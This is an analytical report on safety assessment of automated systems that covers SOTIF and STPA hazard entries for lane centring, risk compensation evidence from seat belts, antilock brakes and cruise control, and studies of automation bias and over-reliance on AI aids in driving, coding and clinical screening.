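The maker has to assess the risks of correct use as well as those of use errors. Unlike SOTIF, this covers users who follow the instructions but change over time. For example, a clinician may use a detection aid as instructed and slowly lose the ability to work without it, and that risk belongs in the file even though the clinician is using the aid correctly. Usability tests will usually miss this loss of skill because it takes months, while the tests tend to last hours and take place before the device goes on sale. The information makers must collect after the sale could reveal it, but only if they choose to measure users' performance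 as well as count complaints.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the losses to prevent. Analysts draw the whole system as a set of controllers, including the driver, that give commands and receive feedback. They then look for "unsafe control actions", such as a command that is missing, mistaken, too late or too short, and work out what could cause each one.

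The process model, which is each controller's picture of what it is controlling, is the most useful part for this report's hazard. A driver's picture might be "lane centring is on, it can handle this bend, and it will warn me if it can't." After 300 bends without trouble, the driver may infer from that feedback, reasonably but wrongly, that the system can handle any bend. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) also argues that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk as people and organisations adapt, so a safe design can become unsafe after release.

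STPA can therefore accommodate all three drivers. The medical terms in this table are applied by analogy:

| What the driver does | ISO 21448 | IEC 62366-1 | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops watching | Indirect misuse | Use error | Missing steering command, caused by a mistaken picture of the system |
| Follows instructions but drives faster | No entry of its own; raises severity | Correct use | Speed command unsafe for the conditions |
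| Loses steering skill | No entry of its own; lowers controllability | Correct use, then a use error when the skill is needed | Steering command late or too strong |

STPA does not give probabilities. An analyst who models the driver only as a newcomer will also miss how the driver's behavior drifts over time, so the analyst needs to redraw the diagram for a driver with a year's experience.

Analysts also have to decide whether a driver's behaviour is a hazard or a cause. In a SOTIF analysis that used STPA, Becker and colleagues first listed bungled transfers of control and accidentally switching off a safety function as hazards from driver misuse. They later reclassified both as triggering events that could lead to one of their other hazards, such as leaving the lane. That approach works for inattention, which leads to harm when the system makes an error. A driver's loss of skill should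 also have its own entry in the list of hazards, because it can cause a crash when the system is off.

### A worked entry for lane centring

The entry below is for an invented car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises. Becker and colleagues identified the hazard, and the triggering condition resembles Patel and Jung's scenario of missing lane markings. All the claims about the driver are predictions that need testing.

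| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Lane centring on divided motorways. The driver watches the road and steers when necessary. |
| Hazard | The car leaves its lane while the system is on. |
| Triggering condition | Lane markings are worn or missing on a bend. |
| Functional insufficiency | The camera loses the edge of the lane, and the system doesn't warn the driver. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Indirect: the driver looks at a phone. Direct: the driver switches the system on in a town. |
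| Second insufficiency | The driver-monitoring camera misses one lapse of attention in ten. |
| Harm and rating | Collision with a barrier or another vehicle. S3, E4, and C2 for an attentive driver. |
| Driver after a day | Checks often but may misunderstand the modes. Not watching 2% of the time. |
| Driver after a month | Trusts the system and does more secondary tasks. Not watching 6% of the time. May cruise faster. |
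| Driver after a year | Seldom steers on motorways. Not watching 10% of the time. May correct late or too sharply. |
| With the system off | Steering may be worse than before purchase, including in other cars. See separate entry. |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than 500 uncorrected lane departures a year across the fleet. |
| Countermeasures | Warn when confidence in the lane position falls; improve the monitoring camera. |
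| Possible side effect | Drivers may wait for the warning instead of watching. |
| Measurement | Attention, speed and steering corrections in the same drivers before purchase and after a day, a month and a year. |
| Responsible | A named safety engineer at the carmaker, with authority to reopen the analysis. |

Whether the same software meets the limit of 500 uncorrected departures a year can depend on which of the three driver lines is used. Suppose there are 100,000 of these cars and each drifts in this way once a year. Assume for now that drivers always correct the drift if they are watching or the monitoring camera alerts them. With first-day drivers, the number of uncorrected departures is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 200 a year, which is within the limit. With drivers who have had the car for a month it is 600, and after a year it is 1,000, both over the limit.

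Loss of skill adds to these departures. If, after a year, 0.5% of the drivers who are watching correct too late, that is another 90,000 × 0.005 = 450 departures, for a total of 1,450. A better monitoring camera would not prevent those 450, because those drivers were already looking at the road. The true total could be higher, since the calculation assumes that drifts and lapses of attention are unrelated, and both may be more common on long, dull stretches of motorway.

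The driver lines also matter for faults. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a fault rated S3, E4 and C2 requires ASIL C. If experienced drivers are so inattentive that controllability becomes C3, the same fault requires ASIL D. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) similarly found that the ASIL for some hazards depends on the degree of automation. They treated a disengaged driver as a possible case of foreseeable misuse. A carmaker that rates controllability only in trials with new drivers may set the ASIL too low.

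### Is the specification simply bad?

An engineer may object that this class of hazard is based on a confusion, because if a system harms people while meeting its specification, the specification was wrong and someone should write a better one.

ISO's definitions strongly support this objection. An "insufficiency of specification" includes an incomplete specification that leaves the system unable to prevent or mitigate foreseeable indirect misuse. Van der Ploeg and colleagues make a similar point with three overlapping circles for the behaviour safety requires, the behaviour designers specify, and the car's actual behaviour. When a car causes harm without a fault, the specified behaviour doesn't match the behaviour safety requires.

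A specification can satisfy the rules and still need improvement, as an incident in road tests by Van der Ploeg and colleagues shows. A BMW 740d was driving itself in slow traffic near Düsseldorf when the cars ahead sped up and it prompted the driver to take over. The driver floored the accelerator but touched the steering wheel only lightly, and the car did not respond to the pedal because it hadn't detected a firm grip. This complied with UN Regulation 157, under which the accelerator can end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues observed that calling this an insufficiency would make the regulation a possible cause of confusion, and suggested that the car could have prompted the driver to grip the wheel. The incident involved only one driver, and other drivers managed the handover when they had no urgent need to accelerate.

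The objection is weaker when the required behaviour depends on drivers whose own behaviour changes. Suppose the carmaker fixes the worn-markings problem so that drifts become ten times rarer. Drivers then see fewer errors and may watch even less, so the new specification suits the way they behaved before the fix. An unchanged specification can also be adequate at launch and inadequate a year later. Van der Ploeg and colleagues assumed that drivers knew only what the manual told them, and left the effect of earlier experience to future research.

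A better specification could also address lost skill, for example by making drivers steer at regular intervals, but designers would have to measure how quickly the skill fades to choose the interval. The objection is therefore mostly about what to call the hazard. An assessor who can name a design change that would remove the hazard should record an insufficiency of specification and ask for the change. The entry should keep the lines about the driver, because the change may alter the driver again.

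### Extending SOTIF to other AI systems

Work that concentrates on the AI component can easily leave out the person using it. The closest standard for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components in road vehicles. An assessor won't identify the driver's response by following it. Its process begins only after engineers have analysed the safety of the whole system and written requirements for it, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?*. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a SOTIF error model for AI in driving automation, excludes foreseeable misuse from its scope.

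Burton and McDermid argue that SOTIF is limited to technical performance, which is slightly unfair, since they also acknowledge that it covers foreseeable misuse. They propose adding "systemic failures", which arise from interactions among a system's parts and with its surroundings. The causes may lie in technology, human behaviour, management or regulation. They also intend the approach for other complex systems that operate in changing surroundings, such as medical devices and robots, but work it out only for automated driving.

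An assessor could adapt the procedure to an AI assistant that writes software. The assistant's function is to propose code changes for a programmer to approve. One insufficiency is that it misses certain security flaws, and the triggering condition is an unfamiliar library. An example of indirect misuse is a programmer approving a change without reading it. In the entry, the assessor would also predict how carefully programmers will review changes after a day, a month and a year of using the assistant, and how well they will find flaws without it.

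The first step is the hardest to apply to a general-purpose assistant. A carmaker can limit lane centring to divided motorways, but people use an assistant for almost anything, so its maker can't list every task and condition in advance. The organisation deploying the assistant can narrow the problem by writing one entry for each important use. It knows which tasks its staff will hand over, and it can measure how staff do those tasks before the handover.

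## Estimating risk compensation

The road-vehicle standard has no separate entry for a driver with lane centring who now cruises at 125 km/h instead of 110. An assessor who adds one has to estimate how much of the system's safety benefit the extra speed cancels. Researchers have argued about such offsets since the 1970s, and their estimates range from almost none of the benefit to all of it.

### Two theories

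In the economist Sam Peltzman's model, drivers trade off their chance of dying against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness (Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). A seat belt lowers the chance of death at any given intensity, so drivers choose to drive more intensely. This makes them less safe than if they had put on the belt and driven as before, but they may still be safer than without it. The model does not predict how much of the added safety they give up, because that depends on how much each driver values speed.

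In the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk, compare it with the risk they feel, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The theory therefore predicts that a safer car will reduce accidents only until drivers notice that it is safer, after which they will offset virtually all of the benefit. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat. A slow heater makes the temperature in a house swing, but only a new setting changes the average. Under this theory, a lasting reduction in accidents requires a lower target, which Wilde hoped to achieve by rewarding people for accident-free work or driving.

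Wilde's prediction is about accidents per hour on the road, or per head of population, so a fall in deaths per kilometre does not refute his theory. Drivers who speed up cover more kilometres each hour, so they can have fewer accidents per kilometre and just as many per hour. Similarly, if a new cigarette caused half as many deaths per cigarette and smokers responded by smoking twice as many, the death rate per smoker would not change.

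Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers felt unsure of themselves, then returned to their earlier levels within about a year. The episode shows that people respond to the danger they perceive, but not that they would respond to a better car by exactly enough to cancel its benefit. The road-safety researcher Rune Elvik objected more fundamentally that Wilde never explained how to measure the target level of risk, so supporters can explain any lasting improvement by saying that the target must have fallen.

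### The offset formula

Let *e* be the fraction by which a device cuts risk if behaviour stays fixed, and *a* the fraction by which changed behaviour then raises it. The new risk, as a share of the old, is

(1 − *e*)(1 + *a*).

With *e* = 20% and *a* = 15%, this is 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92. Risk has fallen by 8% instead of 20%, so 60% of the benefit is lost. The device breaks even when *a* = *e*/(1 − *e*), which here is 25%. The same change in behaviour matters much more for a weak device than for a strong one:

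| Cut at fixed behaviour (*e*) | Net change if *a* = 15% | Share of benefit lost | Break-even *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% more risk | 135% | 11% |
| 20% | 8% less risk | 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 42.5% less risk | 15% | 100% |

A common rule of thumb is that injury crashes rise with the square of the average speed on a road. By this rule, an *a* of 15% corresponds to driving about 7% faster. The lane-centring driver has sped up by 14%, which raises the risk by about 29%. If the system cuts risk by 20% at fixed behaviour, that driver's overall risk is slightly higher than before. The rule describes whole roads, so it gives only a rough figure for one person.

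An assessor often knows the net cut in the field, *n*, and wants to work back to *a*, using *a* = (1 − *n*)/(1 − *e*) − 1. Any overestimate of the device's benefit will show up as risk compensation in this calculation, even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Suppose track tests suggest *e* = 20% and the field data show a cut of 8%, which gives *a* = 15%. If the tests were too optimistic and the true *e* was 12%, then *a* is only about 5%.

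### Peltzman's evidence and its critics

In the 1960s, US regulators began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protection in new cars. Peltzman used earlier accident data to project how many people would have died without these rules, then compared this with actual deaths. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints Peltzman's conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents causing only property damage had increased. The abstract of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more guarded, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

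The result depends heavily on the projection. If the projection was too low, the rules would look useless even if they had saved lives. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) compared Peltzman's result with other research that had found substantially fewer occupant deaths with seat belts and the new designs. Crandall and Graham later extended the data to 1981 and accounted for car weight, the share of trucks and road type, which Peltzman had left out. They found some sign of extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

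*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) compared data on 236,000 regulated and unregulated vehicles instead of projecting trends. The standards were associated with about 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars were also in fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of the shift Peltzman had reported.

Studies of seat-belt laws have found more mixed results. Evans and Graham analysed all 50 US states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that the laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%, close to what engineers had predicted. They therefore rejected risk homeostasis. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

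Such percentages are easy to misread because the groups differ in size. In a hypothetical country where 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians die each year, an 8% fall in occupant deaths means 64 fewer deaths, and a 9% rise in pedestrian deaths means 18 more. These extra deaths offset 28% of the law's benefit and fall on people it does not protect. An assessor should therefore apply the formula to each group separately before adding the results.

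### Antilock brakes

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They performed so well on test tracks that one German analysis predicted 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes if every car had them. They then became the best-known test of Wilde's theory.

In Munich, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* states their hypothesis, taken from Wilde, that drivers would cancel the brakes' benefit by taking less care. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Drivers with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also drove faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-collisions.

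The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that behaviour changed, but the study is weaker evidence that the change cancelled out the brakes' whole safety benefit. Leonard Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, pointed out that the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and that those the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. On that reading, the brakes reduced harm even though the number of crashes stayed the same. Taxi drivers also have a stronger motive than most people to drive faster when their brakes improve, because they earn more by doing so.

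Data from ordinary cars were puzzling at first. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, found no change in the frequency or cost of claims. Canadian insurers recorded 9% fewer claims, but the average claim cost 10% more, so the total cost barely changed. Early US data also showed 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road.

*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) examined US crashes from 1995 to 2007. Antilock brakes reduced total crashes by 6% in cars and 8% in light trucks and vans. Their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because cars with them hit fewer pedestrians but ran off the road more often. The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes had shrunk from 28% to 9%.

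That decline counts against risk homeostasis. If drivers were taking more risks because their brakes were safer, the increase should have lasted or grown as they got to know the brakes. The decline fits better with drivers at first letting go of the vibrating pedal in alarm, or pumping it as they would have pumped older brakes. Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase occurred almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Kahane and Dang still had no convincing explanation for the remaining 9%.

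Direct observation has not settled whether antilock brakes lead ordinary drivers to take more risk. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lent people six instrumented cars for two months each, one month with antilock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes. A study of that size could miss a small change. But in Oslo, taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle ahead at 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. Evans (2004), in *Environment, roadway, and vehicle*, was confident that the brakes lead people to drive slightly faster, but conceded that no rigorous study had shown it. He cited the Norwegian taxis, speeding tickets in Oregon and shows of hands at lectures.

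### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chooses and slows down to keep a set gap behind other vehicles. Manufacturers designed it mainly for comfort. If it would improve safety only slightly when drivers don't change their behaviour, even a modest increase in speed makes its net effect on safety negative.

In a trial of a prototype on a busy highway, Ward and colleagues (1995) found that drivers set the system to higher speeds than they drove without it, and followed more closely. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) also found higher speeds and shorter minimum gaps in a simulator, whether or not participants were normally fast drivers. Stanton and colleagues (1997) found no difference in either measure. Some of these early experiments also found that drivers reacted late when the system reached its limits, but this is a failure to monitor rather than a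 choice to take more risk.

These results support adding speed and following distance to a hazard entry for cruise control, but they are too old and the trials too short to supply a value of *a* for cars on sale now. A carmaker can get a better estimate by comparing the speeds of the same drivers on the same roads with the system on and off. That comparison may still overstate the system's effect on speed, because drivers tend to switch cruise control on when the road is clear and they would have driven faster anyway.

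### Where the predicted offset did not appear

Public-health researchers have often worried that people who feel protected from a sexually transmitted infection will use condoms less or have more partners. According to *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China*, trials of male circumcision, preventive drugs, vaccines and antiretroviral treatment showed little or no such change. Studies of girls vaccinated against the human papilloma virus also found very little. In the paper's model of an HIV vaccine in Sichuan, a worst case labelled "100% risk compensation" reduced the share of infections averted from 23% to 18%. Because this "100%" removed only about a fifth of the benefit, an assessor should check what such a percentage refers to.

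Vaccine trials are limited evidence of risk compensation because participants usually receive counselling and may not know whether they got the real vaccine. People who are sure of their protection could behave differently. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but concluded that this compensation for the mask's protection was "at best partial".

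Studies of bicycle helmets have had conflicting results. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues had cyclists ride a test route with and without a helmet, gave them up to two hours to get used to the helmet, and found no resulting increase in speed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), participants who wore a helmet, which they were told was just a mount for an eye tracker, took more risks in a laboratory task than those who wore the tracker on a baseball cap. Peltzman's model cannot explain this, because a helmet doesn't make a laboratory task any safer. If the effect is real, protective equipment may affect behaviour in ways that researchers would miss if they looked only for rational trade-offs.

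### When to expect compensation

In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the dispute and proposed that people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure that they don't notice, that doesn't affect them, that gives them no reason to change their behavior, or that leaves them no freedom to change it.

Risk compensation can depend on whether people notice a safety feature. Surveys found that many owners of cars with antilock brakes didn't know they had them. In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, those who had been shown what the brakes could do accelerated faster and took a curve at higher speed than those who had not. People driving go-carts also sped up when they put on a seat belt after first driving without one. An evaluation that gives each person only one version of a system may miss this response.

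Each of Hedlund's rules describes when compensation will *not* happen. The checklist can therefore rule out a large offset, but four positive answers only show that one is possible. Applied to an AI assistant that writes code changes, runs tests on them and warns of likely faults, it might look like this:

| Condition | Question | Likely answer for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Can users tell that the system makes their work safer? | Yes. It reports passed tests and caught faults many times a day. |
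| Affects the user | Does it make the task easier or feel less risky? | Yes, especially in unfamiliar code. |
| Motive | What do users gain by taking more risk? | Faster delivery. The motive is weaker if they must repair their own faults at night. |
| Freedom | Can they act on that motive? | It depends on the team. Limits on the size of changes and a compulsory trial release leave less room. |

Hedlund wrote about physical injuries, so these answers come from reasoning about the tool. All four conditions probably hold for a programmer working alone, who might attempt larger changes, work on more critical parts of the system or skip the trial release. A scanner that silently blocks known security flaws should produce much less compensation, because users seldom notice it.

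Elvik added that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for those that limit injuries. Drivers notice improved brakes whenever they use them, but get no such feedback from an airbag. In software, knowing whether a measure prevents failures or limits damage is not enough to predict compensation. A button that undoes a faulty release limits the damage, as an airbag does, but programmers may use it every week and take more risks as a result.

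As in Wilde's point about units, the risk per change can fall while the total number of faults rises. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a year and 5% cause a fault, for 50 faults. The assistant would cut the fault rate by 40%, to 3%, if the team's behaviour stayed the same. But the team then attempts changes that are 20% riskier, which raises the rate to 3.6%, and makes 1,500 of them a year, for 54 faults. The risk per change is still 28% lower than before. The extra changes may well be worth four more faults, but a manager who sees only the rate per change would not know there was a trade-off to consider.

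### How large an offset to assume

If a safety measure meets all four of Hedlund's conditions and an assessor has no direct measurements, the assessor can defend an estimate that risk compensation will offset between none and about half of the expected benefit. The upper figure comes from antilock brakes, which met the conditions for at least some drivers. They cut crashes by 6%, against a forecast of 10% to 15%, so 40% to 60% of the expected benefit was lost. The comparison is rough because the forecast was for severe crashes in Germany and the result was for all crashes in the United States. It probably also overstates compensation, since some of the shortfall came from drivers who didn't know how to use the brakes. If a measure clearly fails one of the conditions, the assessor can start from little or no offset.

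With *e* = 20%, the range implies a net risk reduction of 10% to 20%. If the decision would be the same at both ends, the assessor only needs to state the range. Otherwise, somebody has to measure the behaviour before the decision is made.

In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along 548 km of randomly chosen highway and compared it with 586 km that had none. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and the researchers found no sign that accidents per kilometre fell. Drivers can also see street lighting and respond by speeding up, but a review by Elvik found that new lighting reduced injury accidents in darkness by 28% on average. About a fifth of the estimates in that review showed an increase in accidents, so new lighting may not make a particular road safer.

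Full offset is a poor default because it would have led an assessor to reject street lighting and seat-belt laws. It also isn't the most cautious assumption, since people can overcompensate. *Risk homeostasis theory* (Hoyes et al.) reports overcompensation in specific driving behaviours in a simulator, although nobody can be hurt there. An assessor who wants a worst case should test values of *a* beyond the break-even point. This matters most when the harm is rare and severe. For example, the net benefit of antilock brakes in fatal crashes was close to zero even though crashes as a whole declined.

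## Measuring over-reliance on a working system

Drivers who speed up because they have better brakes usually know they are going faster. Over-reliance is harder for users to notice, because people who have stopped checking a system don't see the errors they would have caught. Asking users how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to measure over-reliance. An assessor has to observe what users do when the system is wrong and estimate how well they would have done without it.

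### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient while the monitor is silent. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a nurse gives a drug that the monitor wrongly recommended.

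In Skitka's experiment, 80 students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges for events that required a button press, of which there were 100 during the session. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Skitka told the students that the aid could err but that the gauges and map were always right.

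Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students thought, on average, that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

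*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which seems to cover the same experiment, reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The totals imply that they gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed at more than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all events as equally important, which they would not be in a real cockpit.

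### Why people check a reliable system less

Suppose a programmer needs two minutes to check a change suggested by an AI assistant, checking catches 80% of faulty changes, and each faulty change that gets through takes 100 minutes to repair. If 5% of the suggestions are faulty, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes of repairs, twice the time spent checking. If only 1% are faulty, it saves an average of 0.8 minutes, less than the two minutes spent checking.

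In 50 checks at the 5% error rate, a programmer finds two faults on average. At the 1% rate, about two programmers in three find none, and they learn from experience, without doing this calculation, that checking is a waste of time.

People who keep checking may also miss more errors, because rare targets are harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and gave up sooner on images without a tool. Some of these misses may have been hasty button presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Reviewers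 are therefore likely to have more trouble with rare errors when they can't take back an approval.

Over-reliance also depends on whether users have other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation over four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, and alternated between a low and a high share every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed than people with the alternating one. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed these malfunctions very efficiently with either version. The review *Complacency and bias in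 human use of automation* (2010) likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An evaluation in which users only check the system will therefore tend to fail to detect complacency.

These experiments do not show that people check less as a system becomes more reliable. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of the same design with 24 adults, in which consistency seemed to matter more than the level of reliability. The constant system caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some participants and nine for others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the remaining malfunctions they noticed. Both did worse than people whose system alternated between the two levels, who were noticing more than 80% after the fourth block.

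The experiment divided 24 people among four arrangements, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Its better system also failed at one malfunction in eight, far more often than many systems now in use. The programmer's calculation and the search experiments give good reasons to expect people to check less effectively when errors become very rare, but an assessor should treat that as a prediction to test.

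### The harm formula

A simple formula shows how much such a change would matter:

harm = *N* × *e* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *e* is the system's error rate, and *m* is the share of its errors that people miss. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Decisions (*N*) | System's error rate (*e*) | Share missed (*m*) | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100,000 | 5% | 20% | 1,000 |
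| Improved system | 100,000 | 1% | 60% | 600 |
| Improved system, three times the use | 300,000 | 1% | 60% | 1,800 |

The improved system makes 80% fewer errors, but harm falls by only 40% because people miss a larger share of the errors that remain. If use stays constant, the improved system can't cause more harm than the original. Even if people missed every error, there would be 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 harms, the same as before. If use grows, harm has no such limit. At the current miss rate, it exceeds 1,000 once use has risen by more than two thirds.

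Whether a rise to 1,800 harms leaves people worse off depends on whether and how the other 200,000 decisions were made before. If staff made them unaided and got 2% wrong, those decisions used to cause 4,000 harms and now cause 1,200. If nobody made them, because the system was too unreliable or too expensive to use, all 1,200 harms are new, and the organisation has to weigh them against whatever the extra decisions achieve.

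The formula also gives every missed error the same weight, however much harm it does. It is usually better to apply it separately to minor and serious errors, and to errors of omission and commission, since people may miss them at different rates. The students in Skitka's study missed 41% of the events the aid failed to flag and followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

### Clinicians and wrong AI advice

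People would have missed some of the errors in *m* anyway. To find out how much over-reliance contributes to *m*, an assessor needs to test the same people, or a comparable group, without the system.

One experiment did this with radiology readers in Britain's National Health Service. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, describes the results. Ten readers examined 60 breast screenings with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In the formula, *m* was 61%. The readers would have missed 29% anyway, so over-reliance accounts for the other 32 percentage points, which are errors of omission.

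The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Frequent errors may make readers more suspicious of the AI than they would be in a clinic, so the drop could be larger in practice. It could also be smaller, because readers may be more careful when a missed cancer has real consequences.

Wrong advice can also mislead doctors who have had training in AI. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

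The trial had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show how much of the gap was over-reliance either. Good suggestions may have raised the comparison group's performance above its unaided level, in which case the planted errors did less damage than the gap implies. An older experiment with 27 radiologists has the same limitation. Very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly when a simulated AI suggested the wrong category, compared with 82.3% when its suggestion was right. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%.

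In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but that would be possible only if the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time unaided. The figure is more likely an odds ratio.

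Doctors also defer to people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing a senior colleague's second opinion with an AI system may therefore not increase deference. However, one AI system can repeat the same mistake in many hospitals, which increases *N*.

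Disliking a system's advice does little to protect users from being misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate a language model's biased responses as neutral or negative, but after seeing one, they often left their own answer unchanged or made it worse. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimates show only the direction of the effect, because they are very imprecise, with an odds ratio anywhere from 6 to more than 5,800. An unchanged answer may also mean only that the physician ignored the model.

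### The 2,784-person annotation experiment

Bengio and colleagues cite a much larger experiment as evidence of automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value labelled as the AI's, but the researchers had written these values themselves to control the errors. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

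Half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. Bengio and colleagues report that this extra effort made people less likely to correct errors, but also less likely to reject correct values, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to click "incorrect", and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong values than sceptics did, but rejected fewer correct ones.

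Two other changes made no meaningful difference. People who first saw three correct values were no more trusting afterwards than people who first saw three wrong ones, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. The first result is weak evidence about reliable systems, because three tables are a very short track record and more than half of the later values were wrong.

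The type of error made much more difference. Workers caught 82% of the values with a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so their data can't show directly whether workers missed these errors because they deferred to the AI or because the task was hard. The results for one table suggest that difficulty played a large part. The AI's value was correct, and workers who were only deferring would have accepted it, but recognising that it was correct took specialist knowledge and only 21% got it right.

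In the harm formula, *m* can therefore rise without any change in how people check. Suppose half of a system's errors are number slips, of which people miss 18%, and half are rule errors, of which they miss 69%. They miss 43.5% of errors overall. If the next version makes no number slips, *m* rises to 69%, and an assessor could easily mistake the rise for complacency. The assessor can tell the two apart by planting the same set of errors before and after the upgrade, as in a reliance drill.

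### Is it rational to follow a system that is usually right?

If a system is right 95% of the time and a person 85% of the time, following the system every time leads to five errors per 100 decisions instead of 15. Unless the person can tell which five are wrong, overriding the system will usually add errors. On this view, much of what researchers call automation bias is a reasonable choice to follow the system in cases where it happened to be wrong.

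Part of this argument has strong evidence behind it. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If over-reliance on the AI had cancelled its benefit, more cancers should have been found between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, but the trial could establish only that the rate with AI was no worse. The drop among the ten British readers may be real and still be a small harm compared with the benefit of the cancers that AI helps to find.

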